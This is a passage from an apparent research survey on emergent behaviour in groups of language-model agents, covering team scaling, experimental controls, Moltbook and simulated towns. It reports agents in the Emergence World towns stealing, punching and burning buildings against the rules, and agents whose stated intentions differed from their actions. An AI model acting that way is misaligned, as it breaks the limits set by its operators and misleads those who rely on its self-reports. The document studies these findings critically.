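The single agent must run on the team's most capable model, and how it uses its budget depends on the task. On a set of maths problems, it makes repeated attempts and gets credit for every problem it solves at least once. On a single piece of work, such as a program, it uses the whole budget to reason for longer. For tasks where results add up, such as tracking many targets, several agents instead share the budget, work separately and have their results summed.

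Fan and colleagues tried the measure on one programming task, writing a navigation app. They compared a single agent with a team of three, whose roles were chief executive, chief technology officer and programmer. The team and the single agent each had 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Quality was the product of scores for completeness, whether the program ran, and consistency with the request. The single agent scored 0.27 and the team scored 0.34, so Γ was 1.26.

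When the researchers gave the programmer's role to a model specialised in coding, the team scored 0.50 and Γ rose to 1.85. But they compared the team with the single agent's old score, which came from the general model. This breaks their own rule about using the most capable model, and the rise may only reflect a better programmer. When they put three programmers in a row, Γ fell to 0.63 because a later programmer reduced the carefully divided project to a single script. These results come from one app, so they are more useful as an illustration of the measure than as evidence about teams.

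Collaboration gain also differs from an emergent capability. A team that scores 0.34 where a single agent scores 0.27 does the same job somewhat better. In the clearest case of an emergent capability, the single agent would score zero, and Γ would be undefined.

### Single agents and teams on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a much larger comparison of 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the prompts, tools and total computation the same. In the simplest team design, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the others, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work, the agents debated as equals, or the team combined both methods. The single agent got more rounds of reasoning to compensate for working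 alone.

The table shows how much each team design's average score differed from the single agent's, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |
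| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

Across all tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3%. Kim and colleagues examined the run records to see why finance and Minecraft differed so much. In Minecraft, a single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. In finance, by contrast, one agent could study news and regulation while others studied company filings and operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

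So teams seem to help when a task divides into parts that don't depend on one another. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from reading the records. The researchers also gave each benchmark a score for difficulty and for how much each step depends on earlier ones, and finance and Minecraft scored almost the same (0.407 and 0.419).

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The table roughly fits this, although debating teams still gained 6% on office tasks. I would treat the threshold with caution, because the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks, and a high score leaves less room for improvement anyway.

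The finance result is a real gain on the same budget, but not an emergent capability, since a single agent already succeeded on a third of the tasks. The single agent also put its extra budget into one longer attempt, which may not have been the best use of it.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with five team designs on questions that require several facts in sequence. They limited the number of tokens each system could use for reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% correctly on average and the best team design, debate, 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debate scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but 100 tokens is too few for a model to reason usefully. At every limit above 100 tokens, the single agent was either best or statistically tied with the best.

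They explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in view, and M the messages that team members write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can't reveal more about the answer than the material they came from, so an ideal single agent with all the material does at least as well as a team that passes messages.

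The theorem assumes an ideal model. Real models overlook things in long texts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with single models when this becomes severe. The theorem also doesn't account for the work of getting from the material to the answer. For example, the numbers in a long multiplication contain all the information needed for the product, but a message that states the product is still very useful.

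Much of what goes wrong in teams of agents comes from how they are organised. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed runs of seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with help from six experts. The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. The paper sorts the failures into 14 types, grouped under poor specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. A better design with the same model improved results by up to 15.6%, so the model was not the only cause of failure. However, the failure rates don't show whether a single agent would have done better, and the paper relies on other work for its claim that teams gain little over single agents.

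### Results from larger teams in late 2026

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild 200 programs. The agents could run the programs but not see their code. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, typically a leader with four or five workers, did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much.

The researchers deliberately did not match budgets because they wanted to find where extra money helps most, which turned out to be planning. Teams did equally well at half the cost when the workers only explored the program's behaviour and the leader wrote and checked the code. Cheap workers were also useful as planners, but when they wrote code, the team did worse than the leader's model working alone. These results are useful for designing a team, but they don't show that the teams had a new capability,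 because the single agent never got the same budget.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stricter test. It used 12 long, automatically scored tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips and producing computer-checked proofs. Each agent ran on the same small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours. Team members shared a forum where they could post and read notes, and had no manager or assigned roles. The researchers compared three ways of using 100 agents, keeping the best result each time.

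Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers ran teams that large. On two of those four, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working separately.

A simple model explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of many teams is roughly

μ_k + σ_k √(2 ln(B/k))

where B is the total number of agents, k is the size of each team, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and spread of the scores of teams of that size. Separate agents get many tries but have a low mean. One big team gets a single try, so it benefits only if its mean is higher, and on all four tasks the mean fell between 64 and 100 agents. Small teams have a higher mean than single agents and still get several tries. The model correctly predicted whether teams of ten would beat separate agents on 9 of the 12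 tasks.

For emergent capabilities, the more relevant comparison is between one team of ten and the best of ten separate agents. The team did better on 8 of 12 tasks. The largest difference was in writing a computer-checkable version of a difficult proof. Single agents averaged 3.5 out of 100 on this task, and the best of 100 scored 19.0. Teams of ten agents that shared notes averaged 23.2, higher than the best of the 100 separate agents, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8.

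I think this is the best evidence so far that a group of language models can do something its members can't. It still lacks one baseline, a single agent that works for 120 hours and keeps its own notes. On a different task, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average only from 52.0 to 52.7, which suggests extra time would not help much, though it might help more on a long proof. The capability was also new only relative to this model, since one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one team of ten on the same proof.

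These results seem to conflict with the average of −0.3% that Kim and colleagues found, but their systems used a mean of only 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial, and coordination takes up a larger share of a small budget than of a 12-hour session. The two studies also differ on leadership. An orchestrator produced the best results in finance, while adding a manager to the forum teams made them worse.

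### When the members want different things

All these teams had a common task. When agents act for different people, a group can also fail because its members' interests conflict. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study situations in which each person hands over decisions to one AI agent, and separate four things that affect the outcome:

- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match those of the person it acts for.
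- Individual capability is how well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- Collective capability is how well the agents overcome their differences to reach a good overall result.

In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beach road. The motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so two cars that choose perfectly both take it and get 3 each. If one took the beach road instead, the average would be 4.

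The cars in this case have perfect individual capability but no collective capability. Collective capability here means the share of the gap between 3 and 4 that they close. If they drew lots for the motorway, they would close all of it. They could never both get 6, however skilled they were, because they can't both have the motorway to themselves. That limit comes from imperfect collective alignment. Individual alignment would fail if a car took the motorway even though its passenger preferred the view from the beach road.

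Sourbut and colleagues prove that each of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay the same. One therefore cannot infer how well agents work together from even perfect results on separate tests of every agent, or which members are competent from a good group result. To estimate both kinds of capability, one has to observe the agents alone and together. Even then, capability was much harder to estimate than alignment in simulations with 100 random games of various sizes.

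### A capability without a goal

The researchers chose average payoff as the measure of success in the example of the cars. The cars can do well on that measure without having it as a goal, either individually or as a pair. A new capability doesn't show that a group has a goal either. The chemist's linked programs gained a new capability, but the aim was still the chemist's.

Every member of the forum teams was given the task of raising the score, so the members' aims are enough to predict what the team pursues. This is true even though members can read about one another's discoveries and change their approach, which may make the teams look more like agents.

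## How can one tell that a behaviour came from interaction?

When all the members of a group do the same thing, they may have influenced one another, or each might have done it anyway. Suppose 24 copies of a model each pick the letter A nine times out of ten when alone. About 22 of them will then pick A without any communication. To show that interaction produced a pattern, researchers need to compare the group with a null model, a version of the system without the supposed cause, which here is contact between the agents.

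Language models complicate the comparison because they follow instructions closely and their training data includes a great deal of social science. At least five other explanations can account for a pattern that looks emergent.

| Rival explanation | Control that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The prompt asked for the behaviour | Delete or reverse the instruction and run the group again |
| The model recognised a known experiment | Ask fresh copies what the experiment is about, then disguise it |
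| The training data contained the script | Create a situation where following the script and responding to the other agents lead to different results |
| Identical agents have identical leanings | Run the same agents without contact, and run groups of different models |
| People wrote part of the output | Record who wrote and triggered each message, and run a group that people cannot reach |

### When the instructions produce the result

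In 2024, Liu and colleagues simulated how a false story spreads among agents with confirmation bias, the tendency to trust what fits one's existing beliefs. The agents showed the bias, but the prompt had instructed them to. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critical review revised in September 2026, reports a rerun of the simulation without that instruction. The share of agents who believed the story fell from 56% to 33%, so the instruction accounted for much of the effect but not all of it.

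The same researchers reran a telephone game, in which 15 agents pass a message down a line. In the original game, the prompt told every agent to be as accurate as possible, and the message survived fairly well. Without that instruction, the meaning drifted faster, and the drift was not clearly different from that in a line of agents told to be inaccurate.

The program around the agents can also build in a result. *The Contagion Tensor* (2026) proposes switching off the part of the program that could cause the behaviour by design, keeping everything else the same, and measuring again. For example, if negative posts spread fastest in a simulation that has a module for amplifying sentiment, the researcher would rerun it without the module. An effect that disappears was an artefact of the program, but one that remains did not necessarily come from interaction, because the agents' prompts or training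 could still explain it.

### When the models know the experiment

According to the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance, people adjust their relationships so that, for example, the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend. Cisneros-Velarde tested this on language models in 2024 by telling each agent who liked whom and asking how it would change its own opinions. When PIMMUR repeated the experiment, the agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning, and 60.7% of the groups of three ended up balanced.

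The share fell to 34.4% in a redesigned version where agents had varied profiles, inferred one another's loyalties from conversation, and got no hint of the theory. Having to infer loyalties made almost no difference by itself. Varied profiles lowered the share by 14 points, and the drop reached 26 points when the researchers also disguised the study's purpose. Much of the balance had apparently come from the models' knowledge of the theory.

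Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise the same objection to the naming-game experiments. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled, what to do after a successful match and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and advised repeating a choice that had worked, and many predicted that the players would settle on one option. The agents in the experiments may therefore have been reproducing a result from their training data.

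*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the naming-game results. When asked whether they were facing one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. A script for two players would not produce agreement across a group, because if every agent stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters. A memorised ending also can't explain why a committed minority could overturn a convention, or why some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned one without such a minority.

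This is good evidence against a fixed script for the whole group. The agents' individual rule, roughly "repeat what worked", may still come partly from the training data, but the agreement can be emergent even if the rule isn't original. Termites didn't invent their rule for dropping pellets, and the mound still depends on how they affect one another. Barrie and Törnberg's objection is stronger against the claim that language models form conventions the way people do.

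They also object that the experiment's code narrows an agent's list of names to the last one that matched, which would make repetition trivial. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule is a standard part of the game and treats all names alike, so it can't explain a bias towards one of them. Rerunning the games without the rule would show how much of the agreement depends on it.

### How published studies fare

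The PIMMUR researchers applied six principles to 576 studies from 350 papers. The percentages below leave out studies that gave too little information to judge.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 14.6% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what others do, not to figures the researcher supplies | 7.4% |
| Memory | Agents retain what happened earlier | 16.5% |
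| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 53.3% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot work out what the experiment is testing | 62.3% |
| Realism | Claims about human-like behaviour rest on human data, not only on theory | 63.9% |

Only 14 studies (8.9%) met all six principles. When six current models read the instructions, they identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases, most often for classic games about cooperation and bargaining. An earlier check with older models gave 50.8%, but it covered only 39 papers, so the rise may partly reflect the different sample.

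The figure for minimal control is rough because language models judged the studies, and one passed 28% of them while another passed 73%. The low failure rate for interaction is weak evidence that interaction caused the results. Agents in most studies respond to one another, but the social balance experiment shows that this can contribute almost nothing to the result.

Two other reruns gave mixed results, and better controls didn't make every emergent pattern disappear. In one, agents were fairly ready to change their answers after reading how many others had chosen each one, but less so after hearing the others' views in a discussion. The other repeated a 2023 simulation of friendships by De Marzo and colleagues, in which agents saw how many friends everyone had and a few became far more popular than the rest. This still happened when the agents had to get to know one another by talking.

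The principles are meant for studies used to draw conclusions about human society. The researchers exempt experiments meant only to find out whether a group of machines shows some behaviour. A convention among AI agents can therefore be real even if we can learn nothing about people from it. But an experimenter studying machines still needs to know whether the prompt produced the convention.

### Testing the mechanism behind a norm

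Researchers who study older kinds of programmed agents usually say that a norm has emerged once a set share of the population behaves alike. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that the required share ranges from 35% to 100%. It argues that this definition doesn't suit language models, because it assumes that designers have built in a mechanism such as learning or punishment, whereas in language models the mechanism is unknown.

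Muralidharan, Kwak and An therefore evaluate norms by their mechanism in *Behavior Is Not Enough* (2026). In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) summarises their argument as a demand for mechanism-level ablations, which remove a possible cause and check whether the norm persists. Chen's own experiments do this, and they also address the problem of shared leanings by giving identical agents different histories.

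In a typical run, each of eight agents belonged to one of two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested the agents one by one, with and without the history of these rounds, and measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own group minus the points it gave the other.

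When agents could not keep any points themselves, the group names alone led GPT-4.1 mini to favour its own group by about 6.2 points, and ten rounds of history added only 0.4. When agents could keep points, so that giving them away left them with fewer, the effect of the names fell to 1.8 and the history added 3.8. Most of the apparent loyalty in the first version came from how the task was set up.

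Chen replaced the history with scripts to test what it contributed. Agents that had read about groups sharing equally showed little favouritism. In all fifteen OpenAI models tested, agents that had read about their own group favouring the other group also favoured the other group. Repeating existing knowledge about group loyalty would not have produced this behaviour, so the result is strong evidence that the agents were copying the behaviour they had read about.

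One needs to vary the history to tell a fixed preference from a response to other agents. In live groups, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but it favoured its own side by 5.6 points when it read a script in which each group favoured itself. This bias was 5.0 points when the script showed only the other agents' choices, and 0.2 when it showed only Astra's own. In the live groups, Astra agents had been starting fairly and then copying one another's fairness, so the same weights could support a very different norm if the first few rounds went differently.

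The scripted tests involve no live interaction, so they show how an agent responds to a given history. The live rounds show which histories a group creates. The sizes of the effects also depend on how the instructions are worded. The history effect disappeared in GPT-4.1 mini when the instructions were in plain prose, but it persisted under all four wordings in nine stronger models.

*NormGym* (2026) appears to show the opposite. In its tests, agents failed to learn unfamiliar norms by watching others follow or break them, and learned only from their own violations. The tasks may explain the difference, since Chen's agents could copy a visible pattern of points, while agents in *NormGym* had to infer an unstated rule. In either case, the share of agents that comply would not show how they learned to.

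### Moltbook

Controls are much harder to apply in open worlds, where agents have many options and no fixed task. The best-known early example is the simulated town that Park and colleagues at Stanford built in 2023. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes how the town's agents produced believable social behaviour by storing memories, scoring their importance and reflecting on them. Believability is a reasonable test of a simulated character, but it doesn't show that the agents influenced one another, since a language model can write a believable conversation between neighbours by itself.

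Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, is a case from outside the laboratory. Agents there appeared to debate their own consciousness, found a religion called Crustafarianism and declare humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examines how much of this came from people. Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. A security flaw had also let people post directly as any agent.

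Li tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. If the gaps average four hours, a standard deviation of one hour gives 0.25, which suggests a timer, while a standard deviation of six hours gives 1.5, which suggests a person.

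Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and looked autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1.0 and looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena, none of which began with a clearly autonomous account. Four showed signs of human involvement, the site's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

A 44-hour shutdown provided a partial check. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits Li's interpretation, since people who were actively prompting their agents would notice the outage first. But the timing scores were not significantly associated with promotional language or other signs of human direction in the posts. Li takes this to mean that timing and content capture different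 kinds of influence, but it also means that the content did not confirm the classification.

Timing can at best show who triggered a post. An owner could use a personality file to instruct an agent to found a religion, and the agent would preach on schedule. Conversely, a faulty server could make an agent post irregularly. To separate these cases, one would need the owners' instructions and a record of every manual prompt.

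The agents that looked autonomous interacted, but only shallowly. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents rarely returned one another's attention. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether this activity is a thin imitation of human social life or a form of social behaviour that looks different from ours.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes the site has no human users in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with Li's findings. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers eight months and over 4 million posts, and finds many of the statistical patterns known from human forums. Those patterns might arise from interaction between agents, but one would also expect them if people wrote some of the posts or if models imitated the forums in their training data.

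### Emergence World

The company Emergence AI avoided the problem of anonymous human posters by building its own simulated town. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The copies had the same roles, rules and starting conditions, and differed only in their models. The agents could talk, work, vote and pass laws. They also had tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings, although the rules prohibited all three.

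| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | What Akkil and colleagues reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes; 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes rose throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme violence; all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes and no votes |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

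These results show that the choice of model mattered, but not that interaction did, since ten Grok agents might each be violent for the same reason.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from the published prompts, character profiles and logs. In one set of 26 runs, a single agent called Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentioned physical confrontations. Calling the town a "violent society" would be misleading, because one agent committed 90% of the crimes by following its prompt.

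The violence may not have caused the Grok town's collapse either. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the original logs that the town's agents seem to have died from lack of energy. Agents in the rebuilt town also died this way, some while they still had enough credits to recharge.

The rebuilt town differs from the original in that its creators used a newer Grok model, made crime more rewarding and adjusted other settings until the agents behaved much like the original ones. They therefore haven't shown that Anchor was equally dominant in the original, though anyone could check this in the published logs. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude agents had the same set of roles and committed no crimes. A useful experiment would give Anchor a neutral profile and leave the other nine agents unchanged. If those nine then committed fewer crimes, Anchor's behaviour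 had probably been spreading to them.

The mixed town comes closer to a test of interaction. Akkil and colleagues could compare an agent there with the agent that had the same role and model in a single-model town, so the main difference was the neighbours. They report that agents behaved differently, and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. This is the right comparison, but it needs many runs because results can vary widely under the same rules. In the rebuilt town, five such runs produced between 2 and 123 crimes each. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each version several times with consistent overall results, but their figures show only one representative run per town.

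### The case for open worlds

*EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's introduction to the project, defends open worlds on the grounds that short tests can't reveal coalitions, changing constitutions or slow drift. After several deaths in the mixed town, the survivors voted to create a new member and then spent days on a welcome protocol and an open letter to it, but the new member never appeared. An experiment with a fixed list of outcomes would have missed this behaviour, because nobody would have thought to test for it.

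Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, add that groups of language models are unusually easy to study because the agents communicate in ordinary language. Researchers can read the conversations, edit an agent's memory, replay events, or ask an agent why it acted. Editing and replaying work as controls, but asking is less reliable. In one of Chen's scenarios, after persecution by another group, no GPT-4.1 agent said it would leave its own group for a neutral one, yet all of them paid to leave when they had the chance. Najarro and colleagues themselves require researchers to separate emergent results from artefacts, so controls are still needed. Researchers can use an open world to find behaviours to investigate, then test what caused them in a smaller experiment.

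Defenders can also reasonably say that agents in real systems share weights. A company that deploys a thousand copies of one model also deploys their shared tendencies, so a study that made the agents artificially diverse would describe a different system. But the company still needs to know whether the copies would behave the same way without interacting. If they would, limiting their communication won't help, and the company has to change the model or its instructions.

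## Why do most studies describe particular behaviours and not general conditions?

Jørgensen and colleagues remarked in May 2026, in an appendix on related research, that most work identifies specific emergent behaviours. They cited two works, from 2009 and 2013, and did not count studies. Both works propose methods for simulations of many simple agents, such as flocks of birds, and long predate groups of language models. The remark fits the 2009 work well. The 2013 work is more general than the remark suggests, but it covers emergence and not collective agency.

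### Defining a behaviour in advance

In 2009, Chen, Nagl and Clack wrote in *A formalism for multi-level emergent behaviours in designed component-based systems* that nobody could work out what caused particular emergent behaviours because nobody had a way to specify them. They proposed defining each behaviour as a "complex event" and then breaking it down into the mechanisms behind it.

Chih-Chun Chen (2013), in *A theoretical framework for conducting multi-level studies of complex social systems*, later defined a simple event as a change that results from applying one agent rule once, and a complex event as a structure of such changes. Luong (2014), in *Grammar-Based Set-Theoretic Formalization of Emergence in Complex Systems*, adds that the parts of a complex event must satisfy constraints on when or where they happen, or on which agents and variables they involve.

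Suppose two robots stand in a row of numbered cells. One robot moving from cell 1 to cell 2 is a simple event. A researcher could define a "push" as a complex event in which one robot moves next to the other, which then moves one cell further away a step later. A program can then search the record of any run for pushes and show which rules produced each one. It won't find cases where one robot traps the other at the end of the row, because nobody has defined trapping.

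Chen's definition of a complex event includes both a simple event, which counts as a complex event with one part, and an entire run of a simulation. Not all complex events are emergent, so Chen and colleagues needed a further distinction to identify those that are.

Researchers often don't know the structure of a behaviour beforehand. In that case, Chen suggests describing it indirectly through a macro variable, a quantity that describes the whole group. For example, a researcher could select all runs in which the average crime rate changes by more than a set amount and examine what the agents did in them. This requires less knowledge, but the researcher still has to choose crime as the thing to measure. The survey *Multi-level agent-based modeling* (2012) mentions a similar tool that was set up to look for new urban areas in a simulation of the population of Réunion, and detected them.

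The remark by Jørgensen and colleagues is therefore fair here, although the language of complex events is itself general. It can describe a flock, a crime wave or a price agreement, but each use concerns one behaviour that somebody has named.

Chen also wanted to find conditions, such as how diverse a population must be at the start for its members to separate into different regions. Studies of language models have produced such conditions too. De Marzo and colleagues, for instance, worked out how strongly agents must follow the majority for a group of a given size to agree. Each condition holds for many groups, but it concerns only one behaviour and doesn't determine whether a group is an agent.

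### Subtracting what the agents do alone

Teo, Luong and Szabo (2013), in *Formalization of emergence in multi-agent systems*, wanted to establish whether a system shows emergence, and how much, without first defining the emergent behaviour. They started from weak emergence and extended a method Aleš Kubík published in 2003. Szabo and Teo (2015) developed the method further in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*.

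Kubík treated each agent as a grammar, which here means a set of rules for rewriting symbols. The agents all write on one shared tape, and the symbols on the tape describe the state of the whole system. The method then compares two sets of states:

L_ξ = L_whole − L_sum

L_whole contains every state that occurs when the agents act together from a given start. L_sum serves as a null model and contains every combination of the results from running each agent by itself. The emergent states, L_ξ, are those in L_whole that are not in L_sum.

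Suppose robot A, when alone, walks from cell 1 to cell 2 and stops. Robot B, when alone, stays in cell 3. When the two are adjacent, A pushes B one cell along. If (2,3) means that A is in cell 2 and B is in cell 3, the sets are:

- L_sum = {(1,3), (2,3)}
- L_whole = {(1,3), (2,3), (2,4)}
- L_ξ = {(2,4)}

Only (2,4) is emergent, and the method finds it although nobody has defined a push.

However, the method doesn't show whether the robots have goals. Robot A may be clearing a path, or it may be a faulty machine that bumps into things. To find out, a tester would have to go beyond the method and change something, for example by blocking cell 4 and watching whether the robots get B out of cell 3 in some other way.

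Luong gives an example from ordinary software of an emergent state that serves no goal. Many programs run several sequences of instructions, called threads, at the same time. One thread may reserve variable x and wait for y while another reserves y and waits for x. Either would finish if it ran alone, but together they wait for ever. Luong applied the method to this situation, called deadlock, and it correctly identified the deadlocked states. Deadlock is not a goal of either thread, and it would be odd to call it a goal of the pair.

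### What the subtraction can miss

The method is based on which states are possible, not how often they occur. Suppose robot B wanders between cells 3 and 4 when alone. The state (2,4) is then in L_sum, so the method does not count it as emergent, even if A pushes B into cell 4 every time.

The same problem arises with the two-letter naming game. Agents without a history had no clear preference, so any combination of letters could arise by chance without contact, including all 24 agents picking M. The convention is therefore not emergent by this method if a state consists only of the letters that the agents pick. If a state also includes the agents' memories, every state after the first game is emergent, even one in which the agents disagree completely, because an agent alone has no games to remember. Neither result is useful, so the method is less general in practice than its definition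 suggests.

Kubík's method of combining the separate runs also needs a more convincing justification, according to Luong, who reports that Kubík chose it for lack of a better one. This method combines the agents' behaviour mechanically, so L_sum includes states that could never occur, such as one car having overtaken another on a single-lane road.

### Flocks of birds

Szabo and Teo tested the method on a well-known simulation of flocking called "boids". Each simulated bird follows three rules, none of which specifies a flock: avoid crowding its neighbours, match their average speed and direction, and stay close to them. Kubík's own example was a small Game of Life, whose cells never move, so Szabo and Teo extended the method to cover several types of agent, agents that move, and agents that enter and leave.

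In one run, five ducks and five geese flew over an 8-by-8 grid. Each bird flew straight ahead unless it had neighbours. The simulation stopped at step 12 because the state was identical to the one at step 4, so the sequence would only have repeated from then on. The run produced 12 different states, and all except the starting state were emergent.

Szabo and Teo still needed a definition to decide which of the 11 emergent states were flocks. They required at least five birds of the same type to fly together, each with an immediate neighbour of its own type, and 10 of the 11 states met this requirement. They acknowledge that an expert has to pick out a specific property such as flocking from the list, so someone still has to name the behaviour, though later in the process.

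The larger difficulty was the number of combinations. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Birds | States in L_whole | States in L_sum | Emergent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 767 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 70,118 | 12 |
| 8 | 13 | 509,103 | 9 |
| 10 | 26 | 13,314,066 | 23 |

With ten birds, the computer took about an hour to work out the more than 13 million combinations needed to rule out three states. In the worst case, L_sum has (c × s)^n states, where c is the number of cells, s is the number of states a bird can be in at a given position, and n is the number of birds. Each extra bird multiplies this maximum by c × s, which is at least 64 on this grid.

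### A faster test with a threshold

Szabo and Teo found a way to avoid calculating L_sum. They measured how much of the change since the start was due to interaction, and called a state emergent if this amount exceeded a threshold. Leaving aside changes in the environment, the measure is

D = (1/n) Σ_i (d_i − a_i)

where d_i is how far bird i's state has moved from its starting state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a_i is how far it would have moved had the bird been alone.

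This let them simulate 1,024 birds on a grid of 128 by 128 cells in about nine hours. With a threshold of 0.1, 4,060 of the 4,072 states (99.7%) counted as emergent. Szabo and Teo suggest that the threshold may have been too low, or that crowding may have made the interactions stronger. Either way, the test doesn't help much in finding the interesting states, because almost every state passes it.

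The result also depends heavily on the threshold. On a smaller grid with 64 birds, 217 of 220 states scored above 0.2, but only 3 scored above 0.4, so a researcher could report emergence in nearly every state of the simulation or in almost none. The measure can also fail because it compares distances and ignores directions. Suppose a bird would have flown five cells east alone but flies five cells west with the flock. It moves equally far in both cases, so it contributes nothing to D, although the other birds reversed its direction.

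Szabo and Teo point out that the faster test covers only direct interaction. It would not suit termites or the construction robots that Werfel and colleagues built, because both coordinate through the structure they are building.

### Emergence as prediction

Anil Seth's *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) uses forecasts instead. One quantity "Granger-causes" another if adding its past to the other's own past improves forecasts of the other. A macro variable is "G-emergent" if the parts Granger-cause it but it is also partly autonomous from them. The centre of a flock would qualify if the birds' earlier positions helped to predict where it goes, and its own earlier positions improved the forecast further.

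This measure treats emergence as a matter of degree and requires no list of states. But the researcher has to choose the macro variable, and a poor choice could hide the behaviour. A high score also doesn't show that the system has a goal. A hurricane's position might well score highly, because it depends on the surrounding air and water and the hurricane's past track also helps predict its path.

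| Method | What the researcher supplies | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| Complex events | A definition of the behaviour | Where it occurs and which rules produced it |
| Subtraction (Kubík) | The agents' rules and a starting state | Which states require interaction |
| Faster test with a threshold | The same, plus the features to measure and a threshold | In which states interaction changed a lot |
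| G-emergence | A macro variable and the quantities that describe the parts | How far the macro variable both depends on the parts and predicts itself |

None of these methods identifies a goal or checks whether a group adapts when circumstances change. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues make the better criticism that methods such as those of Kubík, Seth, and Szabo and Teo measure emergence without giving criteria for when collective agency exists. This also describes the 2013 paper by Teo and colleagues better than the remark for which Jørgensen and colleagues cite it. Their own causal framework only partly fills the gap, because it defines collective agency but they leave a theory of when it will emerge to future work.

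### Why researchers keep to one behaviour

Researchers can measure a particular behaviour. In a naming game, they can count the rounds until everyone uses the same letter, and in the fishing experiment, the months until the lake is empty. To find out whether a group is an agent, they need a criterion for agency, a candidate goal, a change in circumstances and a prediction based on the members' own aims to compare with the result. That experiment takes much longer and may not give a clear answer.

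The number of runs required limits how general a study can be. Suppose a team wants to know under what conditions groups form a convention, and tests five models, five group sizes, four networks and four ways of rewarding the agents. That makes 400 combinations, so at 20 runs each, the team needs 8,000 runs to study one behaviour. Many of the experiments by Huang and colleagues had ten runs or fewer per condition. A thorough study would also have to vary details that seem minor, such as the order in which agents act. Chen notes that changing this order can lead to radically different outcomes from the same starting point.

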